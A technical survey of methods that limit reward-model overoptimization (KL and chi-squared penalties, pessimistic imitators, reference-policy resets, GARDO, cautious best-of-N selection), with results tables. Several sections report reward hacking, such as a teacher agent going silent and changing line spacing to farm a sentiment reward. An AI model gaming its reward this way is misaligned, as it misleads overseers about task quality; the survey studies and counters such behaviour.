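| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 | – |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 | – |
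| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Limits on visits to state-action pairs worked better than limits on actions alone in all four environments where the two differ. The gap was largest for insulin, where limits on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. A policy could stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

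Limiting states alone was less reliable. In the traffic task, the state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the reference policy and did much worse than a limit on actions. The theory supports this penalty only when rewards don't depend on the action.

The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. Chi-squared did better in all four comparisons that limited states and actions together, the case the main theorem covers. It did better in only two of the four comparisons for states alone and two of the five for actions alone. Many of these differences are small, but in the tomato grid chi-squared reached 9.17 and KL reached 7.32.

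For the language model, chi-squared was less sensitive to the penalty strength. It improved on the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, which covered a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. At each penalty's best strength, a separate language model preferred the chi-squared policy's answers to the reference policy's 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for KL. More importantly, the chi-squared win rate stayed between 52.0 and 54.0 percent across runs, while one KL run fell to 11.9 percent.

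The other environments don't show the same advantage. In traffic and the tomato grid, KL limits on states and actions also beat the reference policy over a wide range of strengths. A chi-squared penalty can fail suddenly if it's too weak. In traffic, halving its strength from 0.00002 to 0.00001 lowered the median true reward from −1.35 thousand to −54.35 thousand.

An engineer may not be able to avoid this by setting the penalty from the correlation. For insulin, chi-squared with a penalty strength of σ_pred gave a true reward of −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. Under the theorem, that strength should be safe for any positive correlation, because the recommended strength, σ_pred·√(1 − ρ²), is never more than σ_pred.

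The practical algorithm doesn't always keep the guarantee. It estimates the probability ratios with a network, limits the resulting penalty and discards the most extreme values when estimating the divergence. Training failed completely without a limit on the penalty. These measures stabilize training, but they weaken the penalty for very large ratios, which are the reason to prefer chi-squared over KL.

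## When the reference policy is itself learned, or moves

The limits described so far measure distance from a reference policy, and their guarantees are only as good as that policy. A quantilizer's bound on harm, for example, assumes a base distribution that people can trust. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a neural network trained to imitate human text, so it is also a predictor and can be wrong about what people would do. Some methods also replace the reference policy during training, so they no longer limit the distance from the original policy.

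### Behaviour an imitator can't rule out

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1 percent. The KL divergence of the person's policy from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual training measure. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimizer will exploit this gap.

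A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about the person it imitates and averages their predictions, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. It must leave some probability on behaviour that the data could not yet have ruled out.

Suppose an imitator of a teacher assigns probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that the teacher always answers, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that the teacher will say nothing from now on. An optimizer that goes silent incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, for its first empty reply. That reply rules out the first hypothesis, so later empty replies add no penalty. If the imitator instead treated each empty reply as an independent event with probability 0.001, the penalty for 20 of them would be about 138 nats.

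A chi-squared penalty for going silent would be larger, because the divergence is 999. But it would be just as large if the teacher really did fall silent in one lesson out of a thousand, so it doesn't correct the imitator's error.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an ideal imitator whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate behaviour. A program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^(−n), so simple behaviour starts with more weight. The optimizer maximizes a utility function U, such as total reward, up to a fixed time. Then an event E happens that has never happened before. The theorem says that some policy gets as close as we like to the maximum utility, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining period is at most

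(K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d)·log 2 nats

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, u is a number that encodes the target utility, and d is a small constant. (The paper's statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than its proof.)

The proof uses a variant of each program in the imitator's set that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for high-utility actions. If the change adds 30 bits, the variant has 2^(−30) times the original's prior weight. Data from before E can't alter this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then. Once E happens, at least 2^(−30) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the high-utility policy exactly, so that policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 21 nats, however long it continues.

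The bound has no term for the amount of training data or the trustworthiness of the people who produced it. With more data, an event must be more complicated to be new, but the required complexity grows very slowly. For example, "step one trillion" is a short description of something that has never happened. An optimizer can also imitate the reference policy, adding no KL divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget at once.

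The theorem doesn't show that training finds such policies, just as Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors doesn't. To conclude that these policies are dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that nearly maximizing an imperfect utility function tends to be bad, which they support with earlier work. They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any outcome. Under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize utility become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

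### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether real language models have this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

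With an ordinary KL penalty, the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The team therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed total KL divergence per conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of its divergence from the reference policy came in the first few replies. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent only part of the time.

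GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the transcripts of the reference policy's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7 percent of the time. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, the divergence per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

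Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But the one-in-22,000 figure applies only to behaviour that a 10-nat agent always shows, and this agent was not always silent. For the 20-nat agent, the corresponding figure is one in 485 million. The experiment is good evidence that a lasting, simple change in behaviour adds little KL divergence, but weaker evidence that Mixtral overestimates how often real teachers behave this way. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't test the theorem's claim that high-utility policies are simple in general.

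### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to use a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that underestimates the probability of every action. It uses a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. A model is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as plausible. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

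Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and give action B the rest. The lowest values are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, which sum to 0.6, so the imitator asks for help the other 40 percent of the time. In the example of the silent teacher, the imitator would give silence a probability of zero as long as the set included the hypothesis that the teacher always answers.

If the correct model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator ν never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator μ does. For any policy π, it follows that

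KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

Using a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy puts predictor-side conservatism inside the optimizer's constraint, and the reward model can stay as it is. The optimizer was exploiting a predictor that overestimated the probability of some actions, just as it exploits a reward model that overestimates some scores. The pessimistic imitator gives a lower bound on the probability of every action, much as a worst-case ensemble takes the lowest of several scores.

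The pessimistic imitator also responds to unfamiliar inputs, because models that fit the same past data may disagree about a new situation. An optimizer under this limit must also be able to decline to act. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and every policy that acts has infinite divergence from it.

How often the imitator asks for help depends on the problem. In a small simulation, it learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, starting with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on roughly 4 percent of the recommendations. No client left over a run of unsuitable recommendations. In general, the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests become rarer but may never stop. With equal prior weights,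 the paper's formula gives an upper bound on that sum of about 2 × 10^50 for this simulation, so the bound barely constrains the number of requests in practice.

The guarantee also requires the correct model of the demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which is unrealistic for human behaviour, and choosing α requires an estimate of that model's prior weight. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model, so in 2024 Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. Eisenstein and colleagues' work on reward models supports that caution, because it shows that ensemble members can share the same error. A limit this strict would also rule out useful behaviour that the demonstrator would never show.

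### Small steps that add up

Even a trustworthy reference policy gives limited protection if training keeps replacing it. Suppose training has several stages, each of which starts from the previous stage's policy and penalizes only the distance from that policy. If the reward model stays the same and every stage reaches its optimum, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After m stages,

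π_m(x) is proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(m·r(x)/β)

This is the solution for a single stage with a penalty weight of β/m, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) also notes. Ten stages with a weight of 1 therefore have the same effect as one stage with a weight of 0.1. The table applies the formula to the example with four outputs, where the predictor badly overrates D.

| Stages, β = 1 in each | Chance of D | KL divergence from previous stage | KL divergence from original policy | Average true score |
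|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.49 | 4.73 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.26 | 6.76 | −4.9 |

No stage moves the policy more than 1.5 nats from where that stage began. The third stage looks the safest by this measure, although by then the policy produces D almost every time. The distances for the three stages add up to 2.2 nats, but the policy ends 6.8 nats from where it started.

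Real training stops short of each optimum, so the drift is slower. Song and Zhu trained a language model with 9 billion parameters for eight rounds on two small tasks, choosing the next safety test to run and choosing the next step in checking a physics solution. They refreshed the reference policy after each round and used a penalty weight of 0.375. If every round had reached its optimum, the effective weight would have ended at 0.047. They estimated that it actually ended at about 0.14 and 0.16 on the two tasks, roughly three times the ideal value but less than half the weight they had set. After this adjustment, the formula predicted changes in the model's choices fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

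Training in several stages is less risky if people also update the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preference labels for the latest policy's answers and retrained the reward model. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true score. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, though a little remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

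Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The KL weight was only 0.0001, so these results probably depend more on where each round started than on which policy the KL penalty used as its reference.

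*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, warns about runs in which the reward rises steadily while the policy drifts further from its original reference and does worse on held-out tests. It advises engineers to keep the original reference and either strengthen the penalty or stop earlier. It notes that refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the base model's abilities.

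### Updating the reference on purpose

Some researchers deliberately update the reference policy and report better results. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and KTO, using fixed preference datasets.

DPO raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, compared with that ratio under the reference policy. In practice, both probabilities often fall, and the lost probability moves to texts unlike anything in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect this shift is hard to reverse because the objective flattens as the policy moves away from the reference. Resetting the reference makes the objective steep again.

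The experiments used two kinds of update to the reference policy. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way toward the current policy's after every training step. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter model on two general benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update | Arena-Hard, fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
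|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 12.5% | 14.9% | 14.3% |

Updating the reference improved every result, though the gains for KTO were small. At the same KL divergence from the original policy, the methods with an updated reference also produced answers that scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. As in Dai and colleagues' test, quality depended on more than distance from the starting policy.

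Updating the reference too quickly hurt performance, because a reference that follows the policy too closely hardly restrains it. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model with a hard update every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO 47.4 to 42.0 percent, with ties for the rest. With an update every 64 steps, it lost 30.4 to 59.6 percent. A soft update with α = 0.8, which keeps the reference almost identical to the current policy, lost 19.0 to 75.4 percent.

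These methods learn from fixed texts, so the results don't show what happens when a policy can search for answers that a reward model overrates. In that setting, Ackermann and colleagues found that periodic resets improved a policy trained against a reward model to summarize Reddit posts. They argue that resets, like gradient regularization, steer the policy toward broad peaks in the predicted score. If so, the benefit doesn't come from a tighter limit on distance.

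### Penalizing only the doubtful samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) refreshes the reference policy and uses uncertainty to decide which outputs to penalize. It applies this method to image generators, which can, for example, raise a reward for legible text by producing noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

GARDO ranks the images in each batch by the reward that training maximizes and by two other reward models. It treats an image as doubtful if it ranks much higher on the training reward than it does on average on the other two. Only the most doubtful images, about 10 percent of the batch, receive a KL penalty. GARDO also replaces the reference with the current policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it doesn't. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

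He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, rendering text and following instructions about the number and arrangement of objects. The table shows the score that training maximized and the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Instruction score | HPSv3 after instruction training |
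|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty and the refreshed reference let the trained score rise about as fast as it did with no penalty, and they prevented much but not all of the loss in quality. Without the diversity component, HPSv3 fell below the starting model's score on both tasks, whereas penalizing every image raised it. The full method kept quality at about the starting level for text but not for instructions. When He and colleagues continued the text training from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. These results don't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of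 the moving reference.

He and colleagues also tested a mild change of task. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the model trained with full GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without a KL penalty, 27 percent with a weak one and 9 percent with a strong one. The reference model almost never drew ten objects correctly, so a strong penalty for departing from it held back the skill as well as the errors.

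If all three reward models overrate a bad image, the image is unlikely to receive a penalty, and the policy's tendency to produce such images becomes part of the reference at the next refresh.

### Dropping or resetting the penalty in practice

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models trained by reinforcement learning had a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Practice now seems to depend on the kind of reward. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes a KL penalty as typical when a learned reward model supplies the score. Ackermann and colleagues, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, report that recent work has dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. They say it was dropped because it slows training and may not improve the result.

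*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports another argument for dropping the KL penalty, which is that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. The team kept the penalty in its own training because it made learning more stable, preserved variety in the answers and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards. As training went on, however, the KL term began to dominate the objective and the updates shrank, so the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time.

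*ARMOR* (2026) measures distance from the best policy found so far, because penalizing distance from the base model made performance decline rapidly. It describes standard practice as using penalty weights of 0.1 or less, and finds that even these small penalties don't reliably make training both stable and effective.

These works show that dropping the penalty and resetting it are both accepted options, especially for rewards that a rule can check. None of them counts how many developers do either, so they don't show that either is the norm.

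Their reasons mostly concern speed and stability. A penalty toward a recent copy can steady each update, much as PPO's clip does, but it doesn't limit the total drift. Drift matters less when a rule checks the answer, because the reward has fewer errors to exploit. Even then, Ackermann and colleagues found that policies can learn to focus too much on a required format. They warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

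## Best-of-N on familiar and unfamiliar tasks: limiting the selection or lowering the scores

Best-of-N draws every answer from one fixed reference policy, so only the number of draws, N, sets the optimization strength. Researchers can raise N step by step and see when accuracy starts to fall. This makes best-of-N a cleaner test of caution than reinforcement learning, where the training settings also affect the result.

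In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply caution when selecting an answer. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, keeps the reward model's scores but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block instead use a method they call caution, which lowers the scores of unusual answers and then chooses the highest-scoring one as usual. Adam Block worked on both papers, and *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the earlier one as too conservative.

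### Sampling under a chi-squared limit

For each prompt, InferenceTimePessimism tries to sample from the policy that solves

maximize over π: E_π[r(x)] − (β/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The solution is the threshold rule from the section on heavy-tailed errors:

π(x) = π_ref(x)·max(0, r(x) − t)/β

The threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm draws N of them and finds the t at which the weights max(0, r(x) − t)/β average 1 over the sample. It then goes through sampled answers one at a time and accepts each with probability (r(x) − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible score, or with probability zero if the answer's score is below t. It outputs the first answer it accepts.

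In the four-output example, β = 0.57 gives a threshold of 0.93. When the algorithm draws A, it accepts it about 1 percent of the time. It accepts B 21 percent of the time, C 41 percent, and the badly overrated D always. But D comes up only once in a thousand draws, so it makes up 0.9 percent of the accepted answers. The algorithm needs about nine draws on average to accept an answer. Even with a million draws available, it still returns D 0.9 percent of the time, whereas best-of-1,000,000 almost always picks D.

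Extra draws therefore make the sample a better approximation of the target policy without changing the target. With a chi-squared penalty, the number of draws needed is roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor. With a KL penalty, the same sampling method can need about e^(R/β) draws. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 20 draws for chi-squared, before the logarithmic factor, and 485 million for KL.

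The rule also makes any answer at most (R − t)/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy. In the example this factor is about nine, so the expected harm is at most about nine times the reference policy's. A quantilizer gives the same kind of bound.

### What the guarantee requires

Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers to a prompt. Let C be the mean squared probability ratio between a good comparison policy and the reference policy. C measures coverage, and it is small when the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are problems where the loss relative to the comparison policy is at least ¼·ε·√C. InferenceTimePessimism loses at most a constant times

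ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β

The first term comes from applying the chi-squared error bound to the comparison policy. The second is the loss from limiting the search, and the third accounts for the remaining overestimation. The bound doesn't depend on N, provided N is large enough for the sampling to work. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε·√C, so the method matches the best possible rate.

For best-of-N, the corresponding bound is a constant times

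R·C·log(R/ε)/N + ε·√N

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include good answers, but the second rises because it is also more likely to include badly overrated ones. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms are about 0.1 at N = 100, but at N = 10,000 the second is 1, the full range of the reward. InferenceTimePessimism's three terms each fall to about 0.03 within a few hundred draws and stay there with more draws. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where best-of-N can't reach the better rate at any N.

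Best-of-N can reach nearly the same rate under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the largest probability ratio instead of the average. The largest ratio can be much higher than the average. For example, a comparison policy might be twice as likely as the reference policy to give most of its answers, but 1,000 times as likely to give a few that together make up 0.1 percent of its output. The average ratio, C, is then about 3, and the largest is 1,000.

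For questions with a right or wrong answer, the average and largest ratios are equal. If the reference policy is right 20 percent of the time, a policy that gives only those correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so both ratios are 5. Huang and colleagues therefore expect best-of-N to be close to optimal on mathematics questions if N is well chosen.

The guarantee limits the loss but does not ensure that accuracy always rises with N. If the method does better than its guarantee at a small N, its accuracy can still fall as N grows. The best β also depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown and can vary between prompts.

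### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested four language models and four reward models on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and on harder problems from the MATH dataset. They drew about 20,000 answers to each question and resampled from them. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference policy for three of the language models. Best-of-N uses N = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism (ITP) uses the β that worked best.

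| Reward model | Mistral 7B, best-of-N | Mistral 7B, ITP | Llama 3B, best-of-N | Llama 3B, ITP | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, ITP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12.1 | +4.2 | −4.4 | +5.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +22.5 | +25.4 | +11.5 | +14.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +58.3 | +57.3 | +27.4 | +27.5 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +63.7 | +53.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

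With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made all three language models worse than they were without selection, while InferenceTimePessimism made them slightly better. With the largest, best-of-N did better than InferenceTimePessimism. Across the full results, InferenceTimePessimism won 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models but only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones, though many of the differences are within the margin of error.

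This comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, which used its best β while best-of-N had to use a very large N. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, as their theory predicts for questions with a right or wrong answer. The advantage of their method is that a large N is less risky, although avoiding overoptimization entirely usually still required tuning β.

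Huang and colleagues also looked at why the strongest reward model needed no protection. For one GSM8K question, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so drawing more answers to that question can only help. They acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when a reward model already underestimates good answers. A smaller β would bring the method closer to best-of-N and might have closed the 10-point gap for Mistral, but choosing that β requires knowing that the reward model is reliable.

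### Penalizing answers with unfamiliar features

Caution needs only one reward model, unlike the ensembles that Coste and colleagues used to prevent overoptimization under best-of-N. Before a reward model produces a score, its layers turn the answer into a long list of numbers called features. Yu, Wu and Block train a second network to reproduce the features from the tenth layer, using up to 5,000 ordinary answers from the language model. The network learns to do this for typical answers and does worse on unusual ones. The selection then uses

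r(x) − λ·‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

where T(x) is the reward model's list of features and P(x) is the second network's attempt to reproduce it. Calculating the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer again. The idea reverses a method for encouraging exploration, in which an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations where such a network makes large errors.

The team standardized the rewards and the errors to have the same spread. In the experiments, λ is evidently a mixing weight, because λ = 0 uses the reward alone and λ = 1 uses the penalty alone. The paper gives the main setting as both 0.8 and 0.2, but only 0.8 fits the results. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0 percent with λ = 0.8 and 72.5 percent with λ = 0.2, compared with 81.1 percent in the main result. If the main setting was 0.8, the penalty had four times as much weight as the reward.

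The penalty worked less well with the most accurate versions of the second network. These had about half the error of the simpler versions, but accuracy on the task at N = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the simpler versions. Yu, Wu and Block explain that a network that reproduces features too well also reproduces those of unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies those answers.

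The choice of features mattered much more. When the second network was trained to reproduce the output of a network with random weights, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. The penalty therefore depends on what the reward model has learned, even though the second network's training data doesn't mark which scores are wrong.

### A guarantee in a linear model

Yu, Wu and Block prove that caution can do better than best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a point drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions. The true reward is a linear function that depends on only a few directions, all covered by the training data. The learned reward matches the true reward exactly in these directions but also varies in others, where all of its variation is error.

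In this model, best-of-N achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible true reward,

1/√(1 + s²)

where s² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true reward. If the two variances are equal, best-of-N achieves 71 percent. With a suitable λ, caution's average loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. The best available answer keeps improving in proportion to √(log N), so the fraction that caution loses approaches zero.

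The model leaves out overoptimization, the problem that caution is meant to solve. Best-of-N never overoptimizes in this model because the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward.

The guaranteed advantage may also require an unrealistic number of draws. Suppose the penalty measures distance outside the training data perfectly, and the error and each direction the data don't cover have the same variance as the true reward. The upper bound on the loss with caution then falls below best-of-N's loss at about N = 200 if there is one such direction, but only after more than 10^15 draws if there are ten. The actual loss with caution could be smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

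The other assumptions are strong too. The second network trains only on points that lie entirely within the covered directions, and λ must match the size of the learned reward's error. The theorem also applies to networks that reproduce the output of a network with random weights, which is the version that did poorly in the experiment.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Yu, Wu and Block trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions, then used it without retraining on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which covers other kinds of reasoning. The language model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

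| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BBH, peak | BBH, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, subtracting the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by about 3 points. The paper says accuracy rises at every N tested, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

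On both unfamiliar tasks, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, worked best. The difference was largest on BBH, where the reward model alone chose a correct answer 1.7 percent of the time at N = 512. Subtracting the penalty from its score raised this to 11.0 percent, and using the penalty alone raised it to 22.1 percent. The reward model's scores lowered accuracy, and much of the penalty's benefit came from preferring typical answers.

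This resembles staying near the reference policy, because the answers with the smallest penalties are like those the language model usually gives, but it isn't the same as limiting the divergence. Selecting one answer out of 512 by the penalty alone still moves the policy about as far as selecting by the reward model does, roughly 5.2 nats by the usual formula.

The penalty also does better than an ordinary answer from the reference policy. The peaks are taken over values of N that include 1, where every rule returns a single draw, so an ordinary answer to a BBH question was right at most about 17 percent of the time. When high scores mostly go to wrong answers, limiting how hard the search pursues them can do little better than returning ordinary answers. The penalty improved on ordinary answers because it contains information that the scores don't.

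Some of that information concerns format. The prompts specified a form for the final answer. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation that was not in the required form, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block say that on easier problems most answers contain the right result, but some are badly formatted, and the penalty removes those. A simple format check might therefore achieve part of the improvement, but they don't report testing one.

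Someone using this method on a new task can't tell whether to trust the reward model without correct answers to check it against. Of the two rules with a penalty, the penalty alone looks like the safer default, because at N = 512 it scores 0.8 points lower on GSM8K but 11.1 points higher on BBH.

That advice rests on a single small language model and essentially one reward model. The MATH-500 scores are also very low, and the penalty alone beat the combined score by 1.8 points at N = 512, which is nine problems out of 500. The paper doesn't separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones, so poor formatting may explain some of the failures. The second network was outside its training data on both tasks. It may have succeeded because good answers to those questions happened to look like good GSM8K answers, which wouldn't be true of every task.

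### Are limits on the distribution too conservative?

Yu, Wu and Block argue that a chi-squared limit is too conservative because it restrains every departure from the reference policy in the same way, whether or not the reward model is wrong there. They are right in principle, since a penalty on each answer can distinguish between two answers with the same score and InferenceTimePessimism can't. But caution penalizes answers for looking unfamiliar, whether or not their scores are wrong, so it also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers.

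Yu, Wu and Block compared the two methods directly only on GSM8K, the task that supplied the second network's training data, so the comparison doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks. An appendix plots accuracy against N for caution, chi-squared sampling and two other methods. They report that accuracy declined less with caution than with the alternatives, and that combining caution with any of them was about as stable as caution alone. They don't report the value of β or the accuracies behind the curves, so it's unclear whether the chi-squared method was run at a suitable strength.

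Huang and colleagues' results give the criticism some support, since their method did worse than best-of-N in most comparisons with strong reward models. The two papers' GSM8K results can't be compared directly, because the papers used different reward models, though both were called OASST, and the largest N was 8,192 in one paper and 512 in the other. Both used a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, which looks for the best selection strength, such as the best N in best-of-N. It also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and chooses the highest-scoring one. The paper reports that tuned methods did significantly better than standard best-of-N. Yu, Wu and Block included Best-of-Poisson in their GSM8K comparison and consider its improvement limited. They suggest that best-of-N already stays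 close to the reference policy in KL terms unless N is enormous.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores for a particular prompt are distributed. They scale scores from 0 to 1 and use a parameter κ to describe how common near-maximum scores are. With κ = 10, about 79 percent of the reference policy's answers score above 0.9, and the average score is 0.91. Searching harder can add at most 0.09 to the predicted score, so it has little to offer in return for the risk. With κ = 0.1, only one answer in 10 billion scores above 0.9 and the average is 0.09, so a cautious rule may miss most of the possible gain. (They call the first case heavy-tailed, a different use of the term from Kwa and colleagues'.)

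Their analysis, however, understates how much InferenceTimePessimism can raise the predicted score. It leaves out the threshold t and weights each answer in proportion to its score. Without the threshold, the strength setting β cancels out, so changing it can't make the rule favor high-scoring answers more. With κ = 0.1, this version raises the average predicted score only from 0.09 to 0.17. The original rule can raise it much further, because a smaller β raises the threshold until only the highest-scoring answers qualify.

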